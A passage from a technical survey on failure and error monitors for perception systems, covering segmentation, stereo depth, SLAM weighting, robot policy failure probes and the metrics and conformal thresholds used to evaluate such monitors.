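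| Test images and segmenter | MSP | True class probability | SynthCP | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, FCN8 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV2 | 0.923 | 0.891 | 0.930 | 0.940 |
| BDD, FCN8 | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.832 |
| BDD, DeepLabV2 | 0.763 | 0.675 | 0.757 | 0.869 |
| Mapillary, FCN8 | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.878 |
| Mapillary, DeepLabV2 | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.890 |

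FSNet beats MSP by 0.02 to 0.03 on Cityscapes and by 0.05 to 0.11 on the unfamiliar datasets. The monitor trained on true class probability, ConfidNet's target, scores below MSP in every row. FSNet's AUROC is lower on BDD than on Cityscapes. Its AUPRC is higher, from which Rahman and colleagues conclude that it performs better in unfamiliar conditions, but the segmenters make more errors on BDD, which by itself raises the AUPRC.

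They also retrained the monitor with one input removed at a time. These are the AUROCs on Cityscapes.

| Input removed | FCN8 | DeepLabV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| Entropy | 0.942 | 0.933 |
| Image | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Top probability | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Segmenter's encoder features | 0.913 | 0.937 |
| Summary of the logits | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| Predicted class | 0.799 | 0.767 |

The predicted class matters most by far, because an error is a mismatch between the prediction and the scene, and a monitor without the prediction can only learn which places are difficult. The encoder features matter with FCN8, but removing them lowers the score by only 0.003 with DeepLabV2, and on BDD the DeepLabV2 monitor does very slightly better without them. Rahman and colleagues count these features among the three most important inputs and write that FSNet performs worse than SynthCP without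 them, but by AUPRC this happens in only one of the six combinations of dataset and segmenter. Much of FSNet's advantage may come from using a second network to process the image and compare it with the proposed labels.

*Evolving Error States* (2026) takes similar inputs but uses them to repair a mask. Its base model outlines lesions in ultrasound images. The researchers train this model, freeze it, and pass its first mask and its feature grids at every resolution to a repair network. The design works with any segmenter that can supply a mask and a set of grids.

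Repair suits this task because each pixel has only two possible labels, so finding a wrong label also reveals the right one. In a street scene with 19 classes, a mislabelled pixel could belong to any of the other 18.

### Labels from other sensors and from later estimates

Labelling pixels by hand is slow, and people cannot judge by eye whether a wall is 6.2 or 6.9 m away. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) instead have the robot produce the labels by checking its data for consistency.

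Stereo cameras estimate depth from the difference between two views, and a robot can measure their errors by comparing these estimates with readings from a more accurate depth sensor. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, because a monitor trained on their data can run on all of them. A slow but accurate reconstruction program could also supply the reference depths after the robot has returned.

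The other check compares estimates over time. As the robot gathers more views of a place, it usually gets a better estimate of where things are. It can then measure how far off its earlier observations were.

Both checks can give false labels when the reference is wrong too. If a glass door misleads the stereo cameras and the depth sensor in the same way, the robot records no error. This is similar to a gap in human annotations, but the mistakes follow a pattern that depends on the sensor.

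The monitor gets its features from a separate network that processes the camera image. The monitor uses no activations from the system it monitors, and two of the three systems in the experiments are geometric programs with no learned layers. Like ALERT, the monitor can therefore work with almost any vision system, but it has no direct evidence of how the system processed a particular image.

### Weighting measurements in SLAM

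*Simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM) lets a robot work out its position while building a map. A camera-based SLAM program picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a window, and matches them between images. It then searches for the camera positions and map points that best fit the matches. For each match, the *reprojection error* is the distance in pixels between where the program found the point and where it should appear according to the map. Points on the robot's moving shadow, for example, tend to have large reprojection errors.

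Rabiee and Biswas use these errors as labels. Because the matched points are scattered, they use a statistical method to fill in the values between them, and leave out of training any regions where the filled-in values are too uncertain. The monitor learns to predict a cost c between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The researchers argue that consistency over time can replace a better sensor, but they still used LiDAR to check the camera positions behind the labels, keeping only those that agreed with a LiDAR-based SLAM program.

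The predicted cost changes how much each match counts. The program calculates

θ = θ_max (1 − c)/(1 + c)

where θ_max is a constant, and gives a reprojection error of r pixels the loss

L(r) = r² if r ≤ θ, and 2θr − θ² otherwise.

This is the *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of small errors but linearly for larger ones. Suppose θ_max is 2 pixels and a match has an error of 3 pixels. If the monitor rates that part of the image as reliable (c = 0), θ is 2 and the loss is 8. If it predicts problems there (c = 0.8), θ is 0.22 and the loss is 1.3, so the match has much less influence on the estimated camera position. This method doesn't require an alarm threshold, and the robot can keep driving.

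The researchers added this weighting to ORB-SLAM, a widely used program, and compared the modified version with the original on KITTI and on EuRoC, a public dataset recorded from a small drone. In two more tests, they drove a simulated car and a wheeled robot through scenes with glare, reflections and moving shadows.

| Data | Position error, ORB-SLAM | Position error with monitor | Distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures with monitor |
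|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% | no failures | no failures |
| EuRoC | 5.64% | 4.74% | not reported | not reported |
| Simulation | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |
| Wheeled robot | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |

The monitor had little to improve on KITTI, because the original program already worked well. The EuRoC average depends heavily on one difficult recording, where the error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. Without that recording, the averages would be 4.72% and 4.43%. The monitor helped on five of the remaining ten recordings, hurt on four and made no difference on one.

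The results in difficult scenes are more convincing, and the position errors may understate the benefit. The program has no position to compare after it loses track, and the original failed more often, so its average leaves out some of the hardest stretches. But the real robot had few failures. Its dataset covers a little over 7 km, including the training data, so the distances in the table imply at most about 20 failures without the monitor and 11 with it.

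The weighting can also make tracking worse. On two simulated drives with fast turns, the version with the monitor lost track more often than the original. It gave less weight to points on the rough asphalt near the car, but there were few other points to use during the turns. The monitor predicts only how poor a match is, so it doesn't account for cases where a poor match is better than none.

### Stereo depth

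Rabiee and Biswas trained a monitor to classify image patches by the type of error in their stereo depth estimates. A patch is a false negative if the estimated depth is too large, which can hide an obstacle, and a false positive if it is too small, which can create a ghost obstacle. Patches with correct estimates are divided into those with an obstacle and those without. A depth camera supplied the reference depths for about 120,000 frames from a wheeled robot. The monitor, an older convolutional network called AlexNet, learned to associate reflections in puddles with ghost obstacles.

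The monitor's embeddings were useful for debugging. The researchers grouped the embeddings of patches where it predicted failure and found two clusters, one of reflections and glare, and the other of dark strips along the bottoms of walls. An engineer could use such groups to decide what to fix first, although nobody labelled the causes to check how pure the clusters were.

A third experiment used GA-Net, a neural network for stereo depth, in a driving simulator. A pixel counted as a failure if its estimated depth was off by more than 1 m. The researchers compared their monitor with an ensemble of three copies of GA-Net, where disagreement between the copies serves as a warning.

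The published precision and recall seem to be averages over failures and non-failures, because a method that flagged almost nothing still has a recall of 0.5. If so, failures make up about 2.5% of the pixels in the simulated city used for training and 4.7% in a neighbourhood new to both models. The table converts the published figures into more familiar ones.

| Place and method | Failures caught | Good pixels flagged | Flagged pixels that were failures |
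|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar city, monitor | 80% | 5% | 27% |
| Familiar city, ensemble | 74% | 4% | 34% |
| New neighbourhood, monitor | 74% | 11% | 25% |
| New neighbourhood, ensemble | 72% | 6% | 36% |

The monitor catches a few more failures, and the ensemble raises fewer false alarms. Because the figures cover only one threshold for each method, they don't show which ranks pixels better in the city. In the new neighbourhood, the ensemble has the better trade-off, catching almost as many failures with about half the false alarms. The monitor was trained on the same images as GA-Net, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

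The monitor's main advantage is speed. It takes 17 ms per image, compared with 245 ms for the ensemble, and the paper describes it as more than 15 times faster. However, the ensemble's time includes estimating the depth, and a robot with the monitor still has to run one of the ensemble's three copies to do that. If the three copies run one after another, each takes about 82 ms, so one copy and the monitor would together take about 98 ms. The whole system would then be about 2.5 times faster than the ensemble.

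Predicted errors can also influence where a robot drives. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) gives each path on a robot's map a travel time and a probability of failure. One network finds image patches that are likely to cause depth errors, and a second uses those patches to estimate whether the robot will fail to get through. This split helps because depth errors are common enough to learn from, while collisions are rare.

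After each trip along a path, the robot updates the failure probability in log-odds form:

new = old + log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p is the failure probability estimated from the latest images and p₀ is the initial value. If p₀ is 1% and p is 20% on each trip, the estimate rises to 20% after one trip and 86% after two. The second jump is far too large if the robot saw the same puddle both times, because the formula treats each trip as independent evidence. Still, Rabiee and colleagues report over 80% fewer navigation failures than with competing planners that learn without such a monitor. If the planner is too cautious about a puddle, the robot may only have to take a detour.

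### Using several tasks to find the errors of one

A car may run segmentation and depth estimation on the same image, and a wet road can confuse both. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *See Yourself in Others*, built a monitor that exploits such correlations. Each task i supplies a map U_i of its own uncertainty. An attention network then looks at the image and all the tasks' predictions, and produces a map of weights W_i for each task. The predicted error at a pixel is the weighted sum

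E = Σ_i W_i U_i

Training adjusts the weights until E matches the true error of one chosen task. "Attention" here means only multiplying by learned weights, without a transformer's queries and keys. The monitor reads the task networks' outputs but not their internal features.

The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted and true error maps on Cityscapes. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Surface-normal estimation predicts the direction each surface faces, and instance segmentation separates individual objects of the same class.

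| Tasks supplied to the monitor | Segmentation errors | Depth errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task being monitored | 0.494 | 0.483 |
| Segmentation and depth | 0.609 | 0.489 |
| Segmentation, depth and normals | 0.649 | 0.646 |
| All four, with instance segmentation | 0.641 | 0.655 |

Adding depth clearly helps find segmentation errors, but segmentation hardly helps find depth errors. Most of the gain for depth comes from surface normals, which makes sense because depth and surface normals both describe geometry. The fourth task adds little for depth and slightly lowers the result for segmentation.

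The gains may not come from combining the uncertainties. Because the weights can differ at every pixel, the attention network could produce most of the error map itself, whatever the uncertainty maps contain. One result strongly suggests this. A Bayesian measure of depth uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.091 with the true errors by itself, but 0.757 after weighting, the highest figure in the study. Using one weight for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives the network less freedom, lowered the correlation to 0.684. Sun and colleagues could have tested this explanation by replacing every uncertainty map with a constant.

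Results on night images were mixed. With softmax entropy as the segmentation uncertainty, the weighting lowered the correlation from 0.578 to 0.544 but raised the AUPRC from 0.830 to 0.867. A night scene can cause errors in all the tasks at once, in which case agreement between them is not evidence that they are correct.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. A typical error is a *hallucinated object*, such as a kettle in the description of a kitchen that has none. A single right/wrong label for the whole description wouldn't show which claim was false, so designers can label each mentioned object by checking it against a list of what the image contains. The monitor then reads the model's *hidden state* (the activations of a layer) at the word for that object, such as "kettle". This works for objects that the model invents but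 not for those it leaves out, because an omitted object has no word at which to read a hidden state.

Right answers are also less reliable as labels for a vision-language model than for a classifier. *Mirage Probes* studied models that answer without relying on the image. Such a model can correctly answer that a fridge is white just because most fridges are. If that answer is labelled "correct", the monitor learns to rate a guess as reliable even though it would be wrong for a red fridge. Asking the same question with the relevant part of the image hidden, as *Evidence-Order Calibration* did, would reveal some of these cases.

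### Robot policies and failing actions

A *vision-language-action policy* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A single movement is rarely right or wrong by itself, so its label has to come from what happens later. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied a frozen seven-billion-parameter policy on five simulated tasks.

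For each failed attempt, they set the time of failure at the first point when the robot handled the wrong object, dropped an object, or had made almost no progress for 25 steps. If none of these happened, they used the time limit. The 15 steps before the failure count as positive. Nobody checked by hand whether these rules found the right moment, and a robot that timed out may have become unable to recover long before then.

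The monitor is a linear probe on one layer of the policy's language model. At each step, the language model produces an action as a series of tokens, and the probe takes the last token's activations as input. By then the policy has already combined the visual information, so the monitor doesn't need to pool over the image.

The researchers caused failures by covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the number of successful attempts from 57 to 17 out of 100. They trained the probe on these attempts and tested it, without retraining, on images shifted sideways to imitate a shaking camera. A simpler monitor used only the direction between the average activations of failed and successful attempts. The table shows the AUROC for identifying steps shortly before a failure.

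| Monitor and layer | Covered image | Shifted image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 8 | 0.952 | not tested |
| Linear probe, layer 10 | 0.801 | not tested |
| Linear probe, layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Average difference, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Disagreement between actions | 0.496 | not tested |

The method in the last row measures how much the robot's actions change when the image changes slightly, and it does no better than guessing. The probe's 0.972 is close to a score on training data, because the training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting object positions and random seed, so many were near copies of each other. On shifted images, the probe lost most of its lead over the average difference, whose score hardly changed. This suggests that much of what the probe learned was specific to the covered attempts.

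Elapsed time may also explain part of the result. If most failed attempts end by running out of time, the positive steps come at the end, and a monitor could find them from how long the robot has been trying. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may track progress through the task, but they do not compare it with a simple clock. Ahmed and colleagues made that comparison in their study of robot arms.

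The probe also gave too many warnings. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on those images. Some may have been justified, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images. But even if every failure justified one warning, about seven in eight warnings would have been needless.

These experiments leave open whether a monitor works on tasks it wasn't trained on. Gu, Ju and colleagues designed SAFE (2025) to address this question. They trained a detector to produce a single failure score from a policy's internal features, then tested it on unseen tasks. Mahato and Ren call SAFE the closest earlier work to their own, but they test only new image disturbances on familiar tasks. For a fair test, they recommend using new starting positions and random seeds, and testing new tasks separately.

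### What carries over between tasks

The table compares how the main monitors in this section define and detect errors.

| Output | What counts as an error | Where the labels come from | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (FSNet) | A wrong class at a pixel | Human annotation | Segmenter's features and outputs, image |
| Stereo depth | A distance outside a tolerance | Depth camera or simulator | Image |
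| SLAM | A poorly placed match, by size of error | Later position estimates | Image |
| Several tasks | Size of one task's error at a pixel | Human annotation and stereo measurements | Image, predictions and uncertainties |
| Robot actions | A step shortly before a failure | Events in a simulator | One layer of the policy |

Every row uses the same basic scheme, in which a second model learns from the first one's mistakes. Pooling over the whole image is unsuitable for error maps because it discards the locations they have to show. FSNet keeps the feature grid, and the distance-based tumour monitor pools only over the predicted region. The robot monitor avoids the problem by reading a single token.

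No rule for choosing layers has emerged either. FSNet uses only the segmenter's last encoder layer, while the repair network takes grids from every resolution. In the robot policy, layer 10 does much worse than layers 8 and 16, but the researchers tested only 3 of 32 layers. As with object detectors, developers have to try several layers and choose among them using data that isn't in the final test.

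The labels need the most rebuilding, and their number can overstate how much data there is. A single Cityscapes image supplies about two million pixel labels, while all of KITTI gives a detector monitor only a few thousand frame labels. But neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and are wrong for the same reason, so 2,974 training images are much closer to 2,974 independent examples than to six billion. The successive steps of one robot attempt overlap in the same way. More varied scenes are therefore likely to help more than denser labels, which is the strongest argument for having robots label their own errors as they work.

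## How monitors are tested, and whether they transfer

The same monitor can look good or bad depending on which mistakes the score counts, how common errors are in the test data, and how closely that data resembles the monitor's inputs in actual use.

### Ten predictions, ranked

Suppose a monitor ranks a classifier's ten predictions from most to least reliable, and the seventh and tenth are wrong. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one. The tenth ranks below all eight right predictions and the seventh ranks below six, so the monitor orders 14 of the 16 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

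A system that acts only on the predictions it accepts needs different measures. *Coverage* is the share of predictions the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the share of those that are wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 to top 6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.143 |
| Top 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Top 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.111 |
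| All 10 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.200 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The area under it, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages:

AURC = (6 × 0 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 2/10) / 10 ≈ 0.058

Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking cannot reach 0, because at full coverage the system accepts every error. With the errors in ninth and tenth place, the AURC would be (1/9 + 2/10)/10 ≈ 0.031. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtract this best attainable value to get the *excess AURC*, which is about 0.027 here. For a large test set with error rate r, the best attainable AURC is approximately

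r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The subtraction matters when the base models differ in accuracy. By this formula, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.021 for a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 0.0013 for one that is wrong 5% of the time. Judged by AURC, the first monitor would look about 17 times worse, even though both rankings are perfect and have an excess AURC of 0.

The comparison is fairer, but not completely fair, because excess AURC still depends on the model's accuracy. A random ranking has an expected selective risk of r at every coverage, so its excess AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). That is 0.179 for the weaker model and 0.049 for the stronger one, although both monitors are equally useless. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found the same dependence in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers.

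### What each score rewards and hides

The next table compares four rankings of ten predictions, each with two errors.

| Places of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 and 10 | 0.875 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.118 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.272 |

The last two rankings have the same AUROC, but the AURC doubles when an error is ranked first, because that error counts at every coverage and makes up a large share of the accepted predictions when coverage is low. Yet a system that rejects only one prediction in ten would do better with the last ranking, because it would accept one error instead of two.

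*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives confident errors far too much weight. On CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking because the other method made a few very confident errors. Those errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC was partly measuring the annotators' mistakes.

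Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of the number of accepted ones. With accuracy a, it works out as

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

Both rankings with an AUROC of 0.5 have an AUGRC of 0.10, and the one with errors in seventh and tenth place has an AUGRC of 0.04. The choice of score affects which methods rank highest. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets.

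AUROC also ignores the base model's accuracy, which the formula takes into account. A model that is 80% accurate, with a monitor AUROC of 0.9, has an AUGRC of 0.036. A model that is 95% accurate, with a monitor AUROC of 0.8, has an AUGRC of 0.011. The second system lets far fewer errors through despite its weaker monitor. AUROC alone is therefore a fair way to compare monitors on one frozen base model, but a poor way to compare whole systems.

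Any area under a curve also averages over thresholds that nobody will use. Galil and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. The first had better accuracy and a better AURC, but it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. The second stayed above 95% whenever it gave answers for fewer than half of the images. If an application requires 95% accuracy, the most direct score is the largest coverage at which the system achieves it.

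### When errors are rare

None of these scores shows how often an alarm would be true. That depends on the share of errors, π, as well as on the monitor's recall R and false alarm rate F:

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM, their LiDAR monitor, on 6,019 frames, of which 918 (15.25%) contained a missed road user. When set to catch 95% of these frames, the best version also flagged 75.9% of the error-free ones, giving 872 true alarms and about 3,872 false ones. At that setting, the monitor would flag 79% of all frames, and only 18% of its alarms would be true.

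The table repeats the calculation for other recalls they report. The last column shows the result if only 1% of frames contained an error, with the same recall and false alarm rate.

| Errors caught | Error-free frames flagged | All frames flagged | Alarms that are true | Alarms that are true at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 28% | 27% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 55% | 22% | 1.6% |
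| 90% | 64.2% | 68% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 79% | 18% | 1.2% |

At 95% recall, an alarm raises the probability of an error only from 15% to 18%. A vehicle could not brake or hand over control at each alarm, because at two frames a second one would come about every 0.6 seconds. It could run a slower second detector on flagged frames, but this would save only a fifth of the computation needed to run that detector on every frame.

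The absence of an alarm is more informative. About 46 of the 1,275 unflagged frames contain a miss, so the probability of a miss falls to 3.6%. A vehicle might allow an optional manoeuvre, such as overtaking, only when there is no alarm, although one unflagged frame in 28 would still contain a miss. At 50% recall, the monitor could help choose which recordings people should annotate, because flagged frames contain misses almost twice as often as randomly chosen ones. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM as one signal among several in a fallback system.

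AUPRC is hard to compare across datasets because precision depends on how common errors are. A monitor that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs has a precision of 89% if half the outputs are wrong, but only 30% if 5% are. Every point on the precision-recall curve shifts in this way, even though the monitor separates errors from correct outputs equally well in both cases. An AUPRC of 0.6 on one dataset may therefore be worse than 0.3 on another. The problem can arise even within a dataset, as in TRIM, where 13.5% of frames in the training scenes, 16.4% in the validation scenes and 15.3% in the test scenes contained errors. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the test data to a common error rate, or at least report the error rate.

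### When the threshold moves to new conditions

TRIM's 95% recall also depends on labels that a vehicle would not have. Yatbaz and colleagues found the threshold for each recall level using the labelled test frames, which is a standard way to draw the curve. Before deployment, developers have to set the threshold on other data, so the monitor may catch more or fewer errors than they intended.

AUROC cannot reveal this problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and heavy rain raises every alarm score by 0.2. The frames stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the monitor now flags every frame that would have scored above 0.4 in dry weather, including many good ones. If rain lowered the scores instead, the monitor would miss errors, and the AUROC would still be the same.

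Even retraining a monitor on the same data can change the share of errors it catches at a fixed threshold. Across three training runs, TRIM's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.003, but the share of errors it caught at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Detectors have the same problem with their own confidence thresholds. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, turned the boxes from each of two fire and smoke detectors into one alarm score per image. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

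In the work-in-progress preprint *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a detector's threshold on clear daytime images from BDD so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, it missed 28 to 36%. New thresholds for night conditions brought the miss rate back within the limit without improving the detector itself. They did so by accepting far more weak detections, which resulted in 43 to 117 false detections per image.

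### Guaranteed error rates

*Conformal prediction* offers a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Sandireddy's version of the argument applies directly to a monitor. Developers collect n new examples of errors, run the finished monitor on them, and sort the alarm scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of errors, they use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

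and the brackets mean rounding down. The monitor raises an alarm for any score at or above this threshold.

With 99 errors and α = 5%, k is 5. If a new error is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the probability that it falls below the fifth-lowest calibration score is at most 5/100. This bound holds for any monitor scores, even badly calibrated or random ones.

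With fewer than 19 errors, k is 0 for α = 5%, and the monitor has to flag everything. A 1% target requires at least 99 errors. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) emphasises how small these numbers are, which matters because data on dangerous situations is expensive. Still, 99 errors would be most of the failures in the KITTI images that Yatbaz and colleagues set aside to train their camera monitor.

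The guarantee limits missed errors but not false alarms. As Luo and colleagues point out, an alarm that is always on satisfies it. In Sandireddy's tests, a 5% target led to false alarms on 1.2 to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke, and a 1% target led to false alarms on 6.7 to 21.9%. The 1% target caused more false alarms because the detectors found no trace of some fires, so the threshold had to drop almost to zero. A conformal threshold for TRIM with a 5% target would probably flag about three quarters of the good frames, as the threshold in the table does.

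A similar method can instead limit false alarms, using only successful attempts. *SAFE* (2025), which describes the failure detector for robot policies, uses these attempts to set a threshold that varies over time. If a new successful attempt resembles those used to set the threshold, the probability of an alarm at any point during it is at most α. The method does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

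Both versions assume that the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. Calibrating on clear days and then driving at night violates this assumption. So does testing a robot on tasks that were unavailable during calibration, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges for its own monitor. The paper reports that the scores of successful attempts looked similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which is encouraging, but the formal guarantee no longer applies.

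Neighbouring frames can also break the assumption. TRIM's validation data contains 924 error frames from at most 140 scenes, and one parked lorry might account for a dozen of them. Luo and colleagues suggest drawing calibration examples from different scenes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole attempts for the same reason, and each attempt counts once however many steps it contains.

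The guarantee also applies only to the average across conditions. Suppose 90% of errors happen by day and the monitor misses 2% of them, but it misses 32% of errors at night. Overall it misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, which meets the guarantee. In Sandireddy's study, the detectors met the 5% target overall but missed more than 8% of images that showed only smoke, often the first sign of a fire. Developers can calibrate each condition separately if they have enough errors from each and the system can tell which condition it is in. But Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

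Missed errors may also cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but less reassuring for a company whose whole fleet might meet the same conditions at once. They found little clustering in two driving datasets.

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a monitor calibrated on 50 unsafe simulated flights missed fewer failures than its limit allowed. A simulator can supply calibration and test flights from the same distribution, so this result is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for how the monitor would perform in a real aircraft. For a car, the guarantee is most useful for setting the threshold systematically under known conditions, and it needs to be rechecked whenever those conditions change.

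### What a sound test needs

A sound test divides the labelled data into at least four parts: one to train the base model, one to train the monitor, one to choose the settings and threshold, and one to measure the final result. If researchers choose the threshold using the test data, they are partly choosing the recall they report, so it isn't a fair measure of how the monitor would perform on new data. The same problem arises when they use test scores to select layers, window lengths or pruning levels. Shin and Kim avoided it with CANARY by fixing every setting before the tests under shift.

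With video, researchers should keep each scene entirely within one part of the data split and calculate uncertainty by scene. Ten thousand frames from 20 drives provide little evidence about a new drive, even if treating every frame as independent makes the error bars narrow.

Repeating the training several times shows how much of a difference in AUROC, or in recall and false alarms at the chosen threshold, is due to chance.

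Comparing a monitor with trivial baselines shows whether it needs the internal features. Baselines for a detector include the number of detected objects, the highest confidence score and, for LiDAR, the number of laser points. Elapsed time is an obvious one for a robot. Researchers should use the validation data to decide whether a high or a low value warns of an error. Otherwise a useful baseline can look worse than guessing, as the object count did on KITTI. Yatbaz and colleagues do not test object count as a baseline for TRIM. Reversing their confidence baseline would give it an AUROC of 0.564, still well below TRIM's 0.704.

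Baselines also need careful implementation. In one of Jaeger and colleagues' tests, calculating softmax in the usual 32-bit precision instead of 64-bit lowered the AUROC of the top probability from 0.949 to 0.859, because rounding many high probabilities to exactly 1 erased their order. A new monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 would seem to beat this baseline if it were calculated in 32-bit precision, but not in 64-bit.

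Finally, the test should include conditions that the monitor did not see in training, with the threshold left unchanged. Monitors that perform similarly on familiar data can differ a lot on new conditions. *SAFE* reports AUROCs averaged over four combinations of robot policy and simulated benchmark. On familiar tasks, a small network that reads the policy's features reached 0.814 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.803. On unseen tasks, the network fell to 0.780. Mahalanobis distance fell further, to 0.675, probably because a new task looks unusual even when the robot is doing it well. With one policy, however, a nearest-neighbour method beat the network on both familiar and unseen tasks.

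The results for vision models are just as uneven. For example, Rahman and colleagues' pooled features transferred well from KITTI to BDD but poorly from BDD to KITTI. A test on one new dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform on another.

Replacing the base model also changes the conditions a monitor works under, and the change is severe for monitors that read internal features. After developers retrain a detector, channel 37 may respond to a different pattern, so the monitor's old weight for that channel no longer fits. A monitor that reads only the image or the final output avoids this problem, although its error labels also become outdated. Developers should collect a new error dataset, train a new monitor and set a new threshold for each new version of the base model.

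### Why there is no league table

It is tempting to rank FSNet's AUROC of 0.944 for wrong pixels above TRIM's 0.704 for missed road users. The numbers answer different questions. Most pixels in a street scene are easy, and easy cases raise the AUROC. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.7 on 100 errors and 900 good outputs. Adding 9,000 obviously good outputs, such as patches of clear sky, all with lower alarm scores than any error, raises it to

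(900 × 0.7 + 9,000 × 1) / 9,900 ≈ 0.97.

The monitor is no better at the difficult cases, and the system it protects is no safer. The definition of an error also affects AUROC. On KITTI, a stricter mAP threshold alone lowered one detection monitor's AUROC by more than the gap between FSNet and TRIM.

It is more meaningful to compare two monitors on the same base model, test data and error labels. If every task uses the same simple baseline, researchers can then compare monitors' gains over it across tasks, as long as they account for the baseline's AUROC. Raising AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90 removes a third of the wrongly ordered pairs, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 removes an eighth. The direction and consistency of the gains are more comparable across tasks than their size. For example, it would be informative to find that internal features beat output scores for most detectors but rarely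 for classifiers, even though the AUROCs are on different scales.

For a particular vehicle or robot, developers can convert the results into missed errors and false alarms per hour at the chosen threshold. They can compare these rates across tasks such as depth estimation and pedestrian detection, because passengers experience both kinds of failure whichever task produces them. Developers still have to weight the rates by severity, since missing one pedestrian is worse than misjudging ten kerbs.

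## Comparison with other ways of judging reliability

Developers can also catch a vision system's errors without using its internal features. They can rely on the system's own confidence, compare the outputs of several copies of the model, train a separate network to predict errors from the camera image, check the result against another sensor, or look up how well the system did at the same spot before. These methods differ in the resources they need and the errors they miss.

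### Output confidence

A classifier already computes its maximum softmax probability (MSP), so using it as an alarm score takes almost no extra computation. Developers need labelled images only to choose the threshold.

Poor calibration does little harm to a monitor, although Keser and Knoll argue for internal features partly because confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker simulated 10,000 answers from two classifiers that give identical answers but report different confidence scores. One reports its true chance p of being right, and the other reports 0.9 + 0.1p, which is never below 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02 for the calibrated classifier and 0.45 for the overconfident one. Both have the same AUROC, 0.82, because their confidence scores rank the answers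 in the same order.

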